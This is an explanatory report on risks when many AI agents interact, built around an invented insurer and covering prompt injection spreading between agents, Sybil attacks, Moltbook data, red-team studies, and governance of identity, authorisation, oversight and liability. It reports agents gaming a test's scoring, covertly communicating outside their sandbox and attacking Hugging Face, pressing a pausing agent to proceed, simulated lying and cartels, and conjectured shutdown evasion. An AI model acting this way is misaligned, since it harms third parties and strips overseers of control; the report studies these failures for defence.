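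In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. In the group orders, the main problem was that the user's request often arrived too late. Other agents sent it to the ordering agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but it reached that agent's context before the agent placed the order in only 47% to 67% of them, depending on the model.

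The remedies were just as specific. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with the checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers repeated failed runs without changes. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The single agent hadn't received those instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better, but it does suggest that separate agents can do well once they are told which patients come first.

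Not all of these settings resemble dealings between organisations. Researchers who share a budget usually have the same employer, while patients or travellers are independent of each other. Competitors can also rarely share a single agent. The three insurers wouldn't let one agent read all their claims and decide whose customer waits. They might accept a repair shop's booking system that applies a published rule, such as taking cars that are unsafe to drive first. The outcome would then depend more on the rule than on how well the insurers' agents negotiate.

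### Many agents that react to one signal

Finally, agents built on similar models tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can cause problems even if the agents have no dealings with each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their software project the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on one strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

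In a market, such similarity can turn a small change into a large swing. For example, two repair networks might each receive 50 cars a day from many insurers. One day the first network gets *e* extra cars and raises its price above the other's by *k* pounds for each extra car. The next day, for each pound of difference, the insurers' agents shift *s* cars from the first network to the second, relative to the normal split. The first network's deviation from 50 cars is then −*ks* times the previous day's.

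With *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, ten extra cars lead to a shortfall of five and then a surplus of two or three, and the market settles. If the agents respond four times as strongly, so that *s* = 2, ten extra cars lead to a shortfall of 20 and then a surplus of 40. Soon each network is overbooked one day and empty the next, even though each agent is only looking for a good price.

This model is simplified, and Reid and colleagues' example of shoppers' agents switching together from one energy or insurance company to the next is hypothetical. But older automated systems have contributed to real disruption. Reid and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms played a part and American shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Language-model agents could bring similar feedback to markets that used to change only as fast as people could compare quotes.

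Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, and automatic pauses when too many agents switch at once. In the model, letting only a quarter of the agents reconsider their choice on any one day also works. But an insurer that waits will sometimes send cars to the more expensive network, so it has little reason to wait unless its competitors must wait too.

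## What changes when the other agent is unknown or hostile?

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer damages a car far from any shop in the approved network. The insurer's purchasing agent searches the web and finds a garage whose agent offers to replace the door for £480, with a £300 deposit in advance. The two companies have no contract and share no platform. The garage may be excellent, careless or fake, and the insurer's agent has little besides the conversation to help it tell which.

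### Nobody vouches for the garage

Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or even whether the other party is an agent or a person. Past good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty, because a thief can repair five bumpers honestly and then disappear with a large deposit. If nobody checks identities, the thief can return the next day under another name. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

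An unknown agent's mistakes are also hard to tell from attacks. Suppose the account number for the deposit belongs to a private person. The garage's owner may use a personal account, the agent may have copied the wrong number, or somebody may be stealing deposits. If this were an approved shop, the insurer would assume a mistake and phone the manager, but here the phone number may come from the same agent as the account number. The insurer can't refuse every odd request without turning away honest garages, but it will eventually pay a thief if it accepts them all.

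Agents have been poor at judging whether to trust other agents. Reid and colleagues cite a test using the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find a hidden enemy among them. Agents playing the enemy won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study they cite, one persuasive hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

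One party can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. Suppose the garage has ten genuine reviews, four of them good. If the owner registers 90 agents to praise it, the share of good reviews rises from 40% to 94%. Requiring more reviews doesn't help if identities are free. If each identity cost £20, registering 90 would cost £1,800, as much as six stolen deposits. The owner could also pose as three competing garages, so that a high price looks like the going rate.

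### How malicious text travels

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone writes text so that a model treats it as an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page or a document, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text.

Such text can spread from one agent to another and reach agents its author has no contact with. The garage's quote might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to recommend the garage and repeat the instruction. If the purchasing agent obeys, it includes the instruction in its summary for the claims agent, which has never dealt with the garage but trusts the purchasing agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes this as a structural risk of networks in which one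 agent's output is another's input.

If each affected agent passes the text to *n* new agents, and a share *p* of them obey it and pass it on, then each affected agent produces *np* more. The text spreads widely only if *np* is above 1. If *n* is 20 and *p* is 4%, *np* is 0.8 and the text dies out. If *p* is 10%, *np* is 2 and the number of newly affected agents doubles at each step. A better model lowers *p*, but a company can offset that by connecting more agents, which raises *n*.

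The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that harmful ideas spreading between agents were, for now, easy to contain. But the foundation suspects that such experiments don't reproduce the ideas most likely to spread among real agents.

### One tool, many strangers

A compromise can also spread between organisations whose agents never communicate. Suppose hundreds of insurers, garages and car dealers connect their agents to the same free online tool for looking up part prices. An attacker who takes over the tool can add instructions to its answers while still returning correct prices to avoid suspicion. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which such instructions reach agents at dozens of unrelated organisations within hours. A company that has carefully tested its own agent can still be affected.

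Parts of this have already happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake add-ons for agents ("skills") on ClawHub, a site used by owners of OpenClaw agents. The add-ons were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected computers. One reached the site's front page and tricked people into running a harmful command, so at least some of the deception worked on people rather than agents. Reid and colleagues also cite experiments in which instructions hidden in add-ons' documentation got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

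Agents increasingly write the tools as well. According to British government research that Reid and colleagues cite, the share of tools on MCP servers that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship doesn't make a tool malicious, but it may mean that no person knows the tool well enough to notice a harmful change.

Publishers can sign their tools cryptographically, so an agent can check who released a tool and whether anyone has altered it. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, so the site that lists the tools also has to be able to withdraw a bad one quickly. The insurer can protect itself by treating a tool's answer as data rather than as instructions, for example by accepting only a number in the price field and discarding anything else.

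### What the Moltbook figures measure

Moltbook is a social platform similar to Reddit where only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026 and listed about 1.5 million agents within days. Two figures from that first week are now commonly cited as evidence about open environments.

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) looked at prompt injection in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected over about 72 hours. They found instructions aimed at other agents in 506 of the posts (2.6%). One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, and its example text contained a request to upvote a post and follow an account. The sample covered almost half of the platform's posts but about 1% of its comments.

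The 506 are attempts, and Riegler and Gautam didn't measure how many agents obeyed, so their conclusion that such manipulation is effective goes beyond their data. The rate also depends on the sample and the definition. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classified 137,014 items from Moltbook using seven categories of injection and counted about 10% as attempts. A single agent produced 27% of the injections in an earlier, smaller sample, but only 3.1% in the larger one.

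The other figure comes from the security company Wiz, which found that anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained records of about 17,000 human owners, compared with 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could automatically register unlimited numbers of agents. Moltbook didn't check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents too.

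An owner may have honest reasons to run many agents, and a few owners with many thousands each may have raised the average number of agents per owner, so that average doesn't measure how many accounts took part in Sybil attacks. It does show that the platform's own numbers meant little. One post had 315,446 upvotes, about 18 times the number of owners, and a reader could not tell how many independent parties had voted. Riegler and Gautam worried that the silent majority of accounts might be dormant agents that an attacker could activate, but many may have been registrations with no working agent behind them.

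Wiz found that strangers could edit existing posts on Moltbook. Moltbook fixed this flaw only on 1 February, after Riegler and Gautam had collected their data. Someone could therefore have altered posts in their sample, though there is no sign that this happened on a large scale.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

Moltbook shows that people try to manipulate agents, but not how often they succeed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when they succeed. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a lasting memory and control of its own virtual machine, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

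The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed to find a lost email. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that an email contained, but sent the whole email when asked, including the number, bank details and medical information.

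Impersonation worked when the agent lacked context from earlier messages. A researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where he and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access.

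In the case most relevant to networks of agents, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time, but gave in each time after the researcher reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and sent emails intended to make another agent shut down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to manipulate that agent too.

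The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to post a disguised message that would have told other agents to send out their identifiers. It also resisted more than 14 variations of another attack, in which the researcher added tags that falsely claimed special authority. Two agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking that same Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true.

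Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They didn't record every failed attack, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Most of the attackers were people, but another agent could have sent the same messages. Newer models may resist some of these tricks, but Shapira and colleagues doubt that better engineering alone can remove the underlying problem, since models still can't reliably separate instructions from data.

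### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

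Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents looked for ways to cheat the test's scoring program instead, and looked for clues in Hugging Face's systems. Most already had the required answer, but expected the program to check how they had found it too. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

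The agents coordinated by posting discoveries that others could build on, and the work could continue after an individual agent's run had ended. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the board's creator, whose computing budget was running out, handed its work to a successor with more budget left. The successor gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone.

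Agents also used the board to encourage each other. One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack soon joined in.

The agents accessed dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

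The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, acting in a way it hadn't authorised, but to Hugging Face they were unknown attackers. The intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, the agents' principal, connected it with them only on 20 July, so even OpenAI hadn't known whom its agents were attacking.

Nobody knows how much the board changed the agents' behaviour. Agents usually found it while looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted those already inclined to break rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls its conclusions about the spread of bad behaviour somewhat speculative, because many details were still unclear when it wrote, including how much the models had been trained to behave as intended. The Foundation had seen no evidence that any agent tried to stop the group, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, mentions agents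 that refused to take part and a few that took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work together, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. They found no case of it lying about the incident, but could not rule this out.

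OpenAI ran the test without several of its usual safeguards. It later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would do this, but good evidence of what a large group of agents can do without those protections.

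### An agent with several faces

A second incident followed within weeks at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, according to the institute's finding quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

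In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change with hidden malicious code to a real open-source project, though no one had told it to target the project. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, the agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainers (a Sybil attack) and planted instructions for other coding agents (prompt injection). The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Mythos 5 agents from separate runs coordinated through public code sites and used accounts that other agents had created.

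The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The case still shows the risk of judging a proposal by how many people seem to support it, because the several apparent strangers the maintainers dealt with were all one agent.

### Trust no one, or verify everyone

A company can refuse to let its agents deal with unknown agents. Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for companies that want to allow it.

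One option is a narrow agent that treats every counterparty as untrusted. The insurer could give its public website an agent that accepts photographs, a claim number and a quote, puts them into fixed fields and answers standard questions. The agent can't follow links, read other customers' files or make payments, so if a hostile document deceives it, the damage is mostly limited to one claim. The insurer can test the agent by having people play a hostile counterparty and by checking whether it can get around its own limits.

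Such an agent is less useful because it can't negotiate with the distant garage or arrange a tow truck, so a claims handler has to do both. It also doesn't stop ordinary fraud, because a doctored photograph can be submitted in the right field as easily as a genuine one.

The alternative is a capable agent that can compare garages, negotiate and place orders, but only with agents whose principals it can identify through a system that both sides have chosen to join. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, because several independent authorities set and check the rules. In an early example from payments, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase.

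This design limits whom the agent can deal with. If only five of the 40 garages in a region have joined the system, the insurer may miss the cheapest or the nearest. The design also depends on identity systems that are still immature. Verification shows who the garage is, but not whether it does good work or whether someone has taken over its agent. A verified garage is easier to pursue if something goes wrong, but its messages can still carry malicious text.

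Either design works better with a limit on how much can be lost in a single transaction. Suppose the insurer saves £25 whenever it uses an honest unknown garage and loses its £300 deposit to a dishonest one. It saves money overall if fewer than one garage in 13 is dishonest. But that share will rise, because thieves will look for an insurer that pays deposits to strangers. Paying only after the repair removes most of this risk, though some honest garages will refuse the job. A daily cap on total deposits would at least limit the loss before a person notices.

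Model developers can also train agents to be more suspicious. OpenAI is building exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training can have side effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

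### Conjectures about reputation and power

One of the most alarming conjectures about open environments is that agents could gain control of the systems that others use to decide whom to trust. For example, a group of agents might praise each other in a shared reputation register until newcomers accept their good reputations as fact. They would then attract more business and more reviews, whatever the quality of their work. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed this at scale.

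Agents have already kept records about each other on a small scale. After Ash wrote publicly about a secret that a researcher had entrusted to it, an agent outside the study put Ash on a published list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The accusation was false, because the researcher had given Ash the password, which was fictional. Nothing suggests that other agents acted on the accusation.

Wealth might concentrate in a similar way. Stronger agents have won better terms in bargaining experiments. Their owners could spend the profits on more computing power and stronger agents, but this step has no experimental support. Agents might also copy themselves, pay for their own computers and evade shutdown for long periods, or their messages to each other might drift into a shorthand no person can read. Both ideas are conjecture, though Wijk and colleagues found many messages on OpenAI's board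 hard to interpret without the surrounding context.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also suggests that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit help. The one large case so far gives this mixed support. OpenAI's agents did seek each other out when they were stuck, but their goal remained passing a test, even when they had hundreds of helpers and access to another company's servers.

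## Who can see, stop and answer for a failure?

When the invented insurer pays a claim it should have refused, someone has to find out why, correct the mistake and prevent a repeat. How hard that is depends largely on whose agents took part. Reid and colleagues describe four practices that become harder when agents interact. *Attribution* traces an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. *Authorisation* keeps each agent within the permission its principal gave. *Oversight* lets people follow what agents do and intervene. *Evaluation* tests whether the whole system is fit for its purpose, before and after launch.

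The table shows who can see, stop and answer for a failure. It has two columns for dealings between organisations, because organisations with a contract or a shared platform have remedies that strangers don't.

| | Agents under an orchestrator | Peer agents within one organisation | Different organisations with an agreement | Unknown counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure | The organisation, mostly from the orchestrator's records | The organisation, once it joins its departments' records | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them together if their logs fit | Each organisation for its own agents only |
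| Authorising actions | The organisation, which can narrow the permissions at each handoff | Each department, within limits that the organisation enforces | Each organisation for its own agent, with confirmation rules from the contract or platform | Each organisation for its own agent only |
| Human oversight | One team can watch and stop all the agents | Each department, or one team with authority over all | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform for the traffic between them | Each organisation for its own agents only |
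| Testing the whole system | The organisation | The organisation, if the departments test together | Only the organisations jointly | Nobody, except against simulated counterparties |

### Tracing a failure to its cause

An orchestrator's records cover most of what happened to a claim. If the agents work as peers instead, the insurer has to combine logs from several departments. Once a repair shop's agent takes part, some of the record belongs to another company, and that part may be missing or false if the insurer doesn't know the shop.

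Even with a complete log, investigators can't always tell which step caused a failure. Suppose an agent misread a photograph at step 6 of a claim, and a check at step 31 that should have caught the error missed it. Two investigators with the same log could reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. In other cases no step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and conclude that investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

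A company may also find the agent that caused a failure but not the person responsible for it. If the claims, fraud and retention agents all log in as "claims-service", the payment record can't show whose agent released the money. Similarly, if one assistant serves twenty employees and its log doesn't record who made each request, the company can't trace an action to the employee who asked for it. A company can fix this by giving each agent its own account and a named owner, and the technology for that is mature.

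When an incident involves two companies, it must also be possible to match the entries in their logs. The insurer's log may show a repair order sent at 10:00:02, and the shop's log an order received at 10:00:03. If the shop receives orders from ten insurers and the entries carry no common order number, nobody can be sure that both refer to the same order. Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit system in which each company keeps its own log, uses the same identifiers for agents as the other, and signs its part cryptographically. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. If each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, a company can't rewrite an old entry unnoticed, because the fingerprint in the next entry would no longer match.

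A signed entry that reads "door ordered" proves that the shop made that statement, not that it ordered the door. This makes it harder for the shop to tell a different story later. Signatures and tamper-evident logs are established techniques, so the insurer and its approved shops could build such a system now if they wrote it into their contracts. A marketplace could require it of all its members. A general service across industries is still a proposal, and nobody could make a garage on the open internet take part.

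### Identities that lead back to a principal

A joined log is useful only if the names in it are reliable. According to NIST, the American standards agency, agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

RFC 8693, an existing internet standard, already provides a way to identify both an employee and the agent acting for them. To use another system, a program presents a token, which works like a digital pass. With delegation, the token names both the employee and the agent. With impersonation, it names only the employee, so the receiving system can't tell that an agent acted. ZITADEL's *AI Agent Identity*, an explanation by a company that sells identity software, recommends delegation but notes that the standard permits both. It also warns that a token often identifies only an application, which may run many agents, and that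 most logs don't record even that.

Inside the insurer, this is mostly a matter of configuration. Between companies, the shop's software also has to trust whoever issued the token, and the standards for that were incomplete in late 2026. In February, NIST was still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and how to revoke its keys. By the middle of the year, no body had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. In October, NIST published a set of design principles as part of a series, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even the American government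 had no common system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

This is less serious than it sounds, because much of the work adapts standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) counts at least eight organisations working on different parts of the problem and finds less duplication among them than one might expect. One group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for automated programs to prove cryptographically who they are when they visit a website. Companies are also selling parts of a solution. Nvidia, for example, has released a platform that controls agents' identity and authority while they run (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

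Communication standards such as A2A and MCP, which products already support, are further along than identity standards. But a correctly formatted message doesn't show which company will honour it. If the shop and the insurer buy their agents from different vendors, their identity systems may be incompatible. Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

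The largest gap is the lack of a trusted issuer of identities for agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, began issuing the certificates that browsers use to check them. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has little reason to vouch for an agent that someone runs on a home computer. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to issue identities for such agents, but none has taken on the role. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, is working on the problem. Its work could help show which company stands behind an agent, though each company would still have to register its agents and keep the register up to date.

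Somebody also has to be able to revoke an agent's identity. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore let credentials expire quickly. An agent that works for 30 days has to renew a five-minute credential 8,640 times. Using one-hour credentials reduces that to 720 renewals, but a thief can use a stolen one for up to an hour. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a common layer that would revoke an agent's access across communication protocols at once. Some organisation would have to run that layer, and the others would have to trust it.

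### A purchase above the limit

Knowing whom an agent represents isn't enough to know what it is allowed to do. Under an orchestrator, the insurer sets the permissions and can limit each sub-agent to those it needs. Peer agents get their permissions from different departments, so a system they share has to enforce any limit on their combined spending. When the deal involves another company's agent, the insurer still controls its own agent's permissions, but it can't cancel what the two agents have agreed. With an unknown agent, the insurer may not know whether that agent has the authority to commit anyone to anything.

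Reid and colleagues describe a server purchase in which an agent missed a cut in its spending limit. Suppose the agent checks its $20,000 limit on Monday, the company lowers the limit to $10,000 on Wednesday, and the agent agrees to pay $16,000 on Friday. If the seller refuses to cancel, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Suppose instead that both agents belong to one company, and the IT department is buying spare servers from the company's own data centre. The cause is the same, but the company controls the ledger that records the transfer and can set it to refuse anything above $10,000, whatever information either agent is working from. If the transfer goes through anyway, a manager can send the servers back and reverse the entry, since no outsider has a claim to the $16,000. The company can therefore correct the mistake afterwards, while the first buyer needed to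 prevent it. The company loses this advantage if the data centre has already ordered replacements from an outside supplier.

*Fresh authorisation* means that the agent rechecks its permission immediately before it commits to a deal. Suppose the company lowers the agent's spending limit once every 30 days on average, at random times. If the agent checks the limit on Monday and makes the deal on Friday, the chance that the limit has changed in between is about 12% (1 − e^(−4/30)). If it checks one minute before the deal, the chance is about 0.002%. Because the limit could still change in that minute, the payment system should also check it for large purchases.

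The buyer can build this alone with existing technology. In September 2026, American agencies also finished guidance on issuing, verifying and revoking access tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidance is for government cloud systems, but any agent that relies on an old token has the same weakness.

A seller might also want to check the buyer's authority, to avoid a dispute. The buyer can't show its limit, because a seller that sees a $20,000 limit will ask for close to that. A marketplace could instead answer "yes" or "no" when the seller asks whether a price is within the limit. But a seller allowed to ask ten times could locate any limit up to $20,000 to within about $20, by halving the range with each question. The marketplace would therefore have to allow only one question, about the final price. A marketplace or payment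 network would have to build this service, because no single buyer or seller can set it up.

A *cancellation period* gives people time to notice problems that got past fresh authorisation. EU law already lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but the rule doesn't cover purchases between businesses. For deals made by agents, cancellation periods are still mostly a proposal. The two companies would have to include one in their contract, or a marketplace would have to include one in its terms. An hour would have been enough for the server purchase, because the correct limit was already on file and the purchase could have been checked against it automatically.

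### Oversight of more agents than anyone can read

Under an orchestrator, one team can in principle see and stop everything. When agents work as peers, each department may be able to stop only its own agents, so the insurer has to give someone authority over all of them. Across organisations, people can watch their own agents and see the messages that arrive, but they can't see what produced those messages.

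Even one company may have more agent activity than its staff can review. Suppose the insurer's agents settle 5,000 claims a day and a proper review takes three minutes. One reviewer can handle 140 claims in a seven-hour day, so the insurer needs 36 reviewers. If it sends only the riskiest 5% for review, it needs two. Reid and colleagues recommend sorting decisions by risk like this and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load is too high, the company should slow the agents down rather than expect reviewers to work faster.

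Reviews may continue without protecting anyone, because people who approve hundreds of requests tend to trust the machine, stop forming their own view and eventually lose the skill to do so. The insurer can measure this by adding claims with known faults and comparing what reviewers catch at normal speed with what they catch when they have plenty of time. It can also keep some ordinary claims for people to decide, so that they stay in practice. Reviewers also need the power to pause the work or revoke an agent's access, because rejecting one payment does little to stop others like it.

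Monitoring each agent separately can still miss harm caused by the agents' combined activity. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that sends ten requests an hour to a repair network's booking system, which fails at 6,000 an hour. Only the repair network would see the total of 10,000, because each company sees only its own agent's ten requests. Reid and colleagues call the remedy *population-level monitoring*, in which a platform combines data from all its participants and slows or pauses the agents when a dangerous pattern appears.

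Some ways to detect and stop failures across organisations already exist. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after sharp price moves. In a 2025 trial by the payments organisation Swift, 13 banks detected fraud better by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. A marketplace can monitor its own members, as long as its terms require them to supply the data.

No equivalent emergency stop exists across platforms. If a harmful instruction spread through several tool registries and marketplaces at once, their operators would have to stop it together, but Reid and colleagues point out that those operators have no forum for coordinating. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted everyone's business because of a false alarm. The operators, a standards body and probably legislators would all have to act before such a stop could work.

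Companies could share incident reports much sooner. Public databases mostly contain failures that have already made the news, while companies find many of the subtler ones internally and keep quiet about them. Members of a platform could agree to report these failures to each other, though each would have to accept some embarrassment for the others' benefit.

### Testing agents that belong to someone else

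A company with an orchestrator can run its whole system of agents in a test environment. A company with peer agents can do the same, but it first has to work out which agents affect each other, and its departments may never have thought of them as one system. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with few agents and limited actions, then making the test more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults deliberately, such as removing a sub-agent, delaying a reply or corrupting a result, to see whether the other agents contain the fault or make it worse.

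Such tests need many repetitions because agents started from the same point can behave differently each time. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a company needs about 300 runs without a failure. If the insurer's agent deals with the agents of 20 shops, the insurer needs about 6,000 runs, and it has to repeat about 300 whenever one shop changes its agent.

The insurer also can't run those tests alone, because it has no copy of the shops' agents. Reid and colleagues propose that agreements between organisations require joint testing in a shared environment, with results visible to all participants. Researchers are building such environments, but companies don't yet routinely make joint testing a condition of doing business. The insurer, as a large customer, could probably demand it of its approved shops, while a small shop would have to rely on a platform or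 an industry body. Solomon adds that organisations should agree on safeguards, monitoring and points of escalation before their agents interact.

Until such tests exist, the insurer can build imitation shop agents and test against those. This is the only option for unknown counterparties, and its value depends on how well the insurer guesses what they are like. A hostile agent may also behave well in any test it recognises as one. Even many failures don't prove that an agent can't do something, though one success proves that it can.

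Test results also go out of date, even when the test was sound, because new agents change the market. A booking agent may pass its test in a market with a handful of other agents and, six months later, compete with dozens for the same few slots.

### Who pays when nothing was the single cause?

An agent has no money and can't be punished, so legal responsibility falls on a person or a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the agents all belong to the insurer, the driver usually doesn't need to know which of them made the mistake, because the insurer owes the payment under the policy. The insurer still needs to know the cause, both to fix the fault and to support any claim against the vendor that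 supplied the agent.

Between companies, the first place to look is their contract. The buyer of the $16,000 servers might argue that its agent made a mistake, but *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, suggests that this argument would be hard to win. After a technical fault, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. Programs can't know that a price is a mistake, so the court asked what the programmer of the program that profited had known, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas a language model chooses its own words and tactics. Its developer's state of mind may therefore be much less informative about a particular deal, and courts have yet to work out what to ask instead.

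Responsibility is hardest to assign when a failure has no decisive cause. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, none of the 1,000 companies in the example of the overloaded booking system caused the failure, because removing any one of them would still leave 9,990 requests, which is far too many.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the test. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let a woman with cancer seek damages from several makers of a drug in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't show whose product had harmed her. A court could divide the cost of the booking failure by the number of requests each company sent, but only if somebody had kept reliable records. It would also have to decide whether sending ten ordinary requests was wrong at all. A contract can settle these questions better. Reid and colleagues suggest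 that organisations assign accountability to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approved it, so that it doesn't depend on finding a culprit later.

European legislation covers only part of the problem. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who develop AI and those who use it in their work. Authorities can fine them, but the fines don't compensate victims. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of several liable companies. But the directive covers only individuals' losses, such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't help the company with the servers. It also requires a defect, which may be hard to show if every agent worked as its maker intended.

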